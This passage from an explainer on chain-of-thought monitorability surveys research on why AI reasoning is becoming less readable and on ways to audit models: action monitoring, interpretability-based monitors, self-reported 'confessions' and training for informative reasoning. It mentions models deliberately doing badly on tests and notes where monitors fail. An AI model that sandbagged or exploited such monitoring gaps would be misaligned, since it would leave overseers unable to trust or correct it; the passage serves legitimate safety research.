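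The perplexity result is more worrying than the one about architecture. Developers have always tried to make their models better at predicting text, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that doing so consistently increases what models can do without written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests that a developer might turn down a new algorithm that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less readable. If ordinary progress has the same effect, keeping reasoning readable could mean turning down far larger improvements.

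AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), based partly on interviews with 25 experts, had warned in May that monitoring might become harder. Its follow-up in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not specify the limit in the system card, so outsiders can't tell when the company has reached it.

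### Auditing a model that writes less

An auditor could watch what a model does instead of what it writes. OpenAI expects this to work for highly destructive actions, which are usually incriminating in themselves. It works less well when an action could be innocent, such as doing badly on a test. Proof checkers avoid the problem in mathematics, but they can't detect a motive.

Another approach is to examine the numbers inside the network. OpenAI is trying to train monitors with direct access to them, and is also working on "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such translation is proving tractable, whereas a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But Anthropic's team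 doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Like written reasoning, a fluent translation may not describe what the network actually computed.

Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* does this by rewarding a chain of thought for how much it reduces an observer's uncertainty about the model's own output. Suppose an observer of the mask problem considers four answers equally likely, then reads the reasoning and is sure the answer is 12. The reasoning has reduced the observer's uncertainty from two bits to zero. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to compress its reasoning.

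This method goes against the advice to leave reasoning text alone, though it doesn't favour any particular content. Its weakness is that text can predict an answer without explaining it. A first line reading "the answer is 12" would supply both bits and contain no reasoning. The researchers found that training made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer in models whose reasoning was undamaged, which is some evidence against this worry. They haven't shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra.

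Written reasoning also lets a user correct the model directly, which monitoring tools don't. A user can delete the line "there are 2 days in a day", and the model will continue from the remaining text. A user could find the same mistake in a translation of the model's internal activity, but editing the translation, which only describes the reasoning, wouldn't change the answer unless a tool could turn the edit back into a change inside the network.
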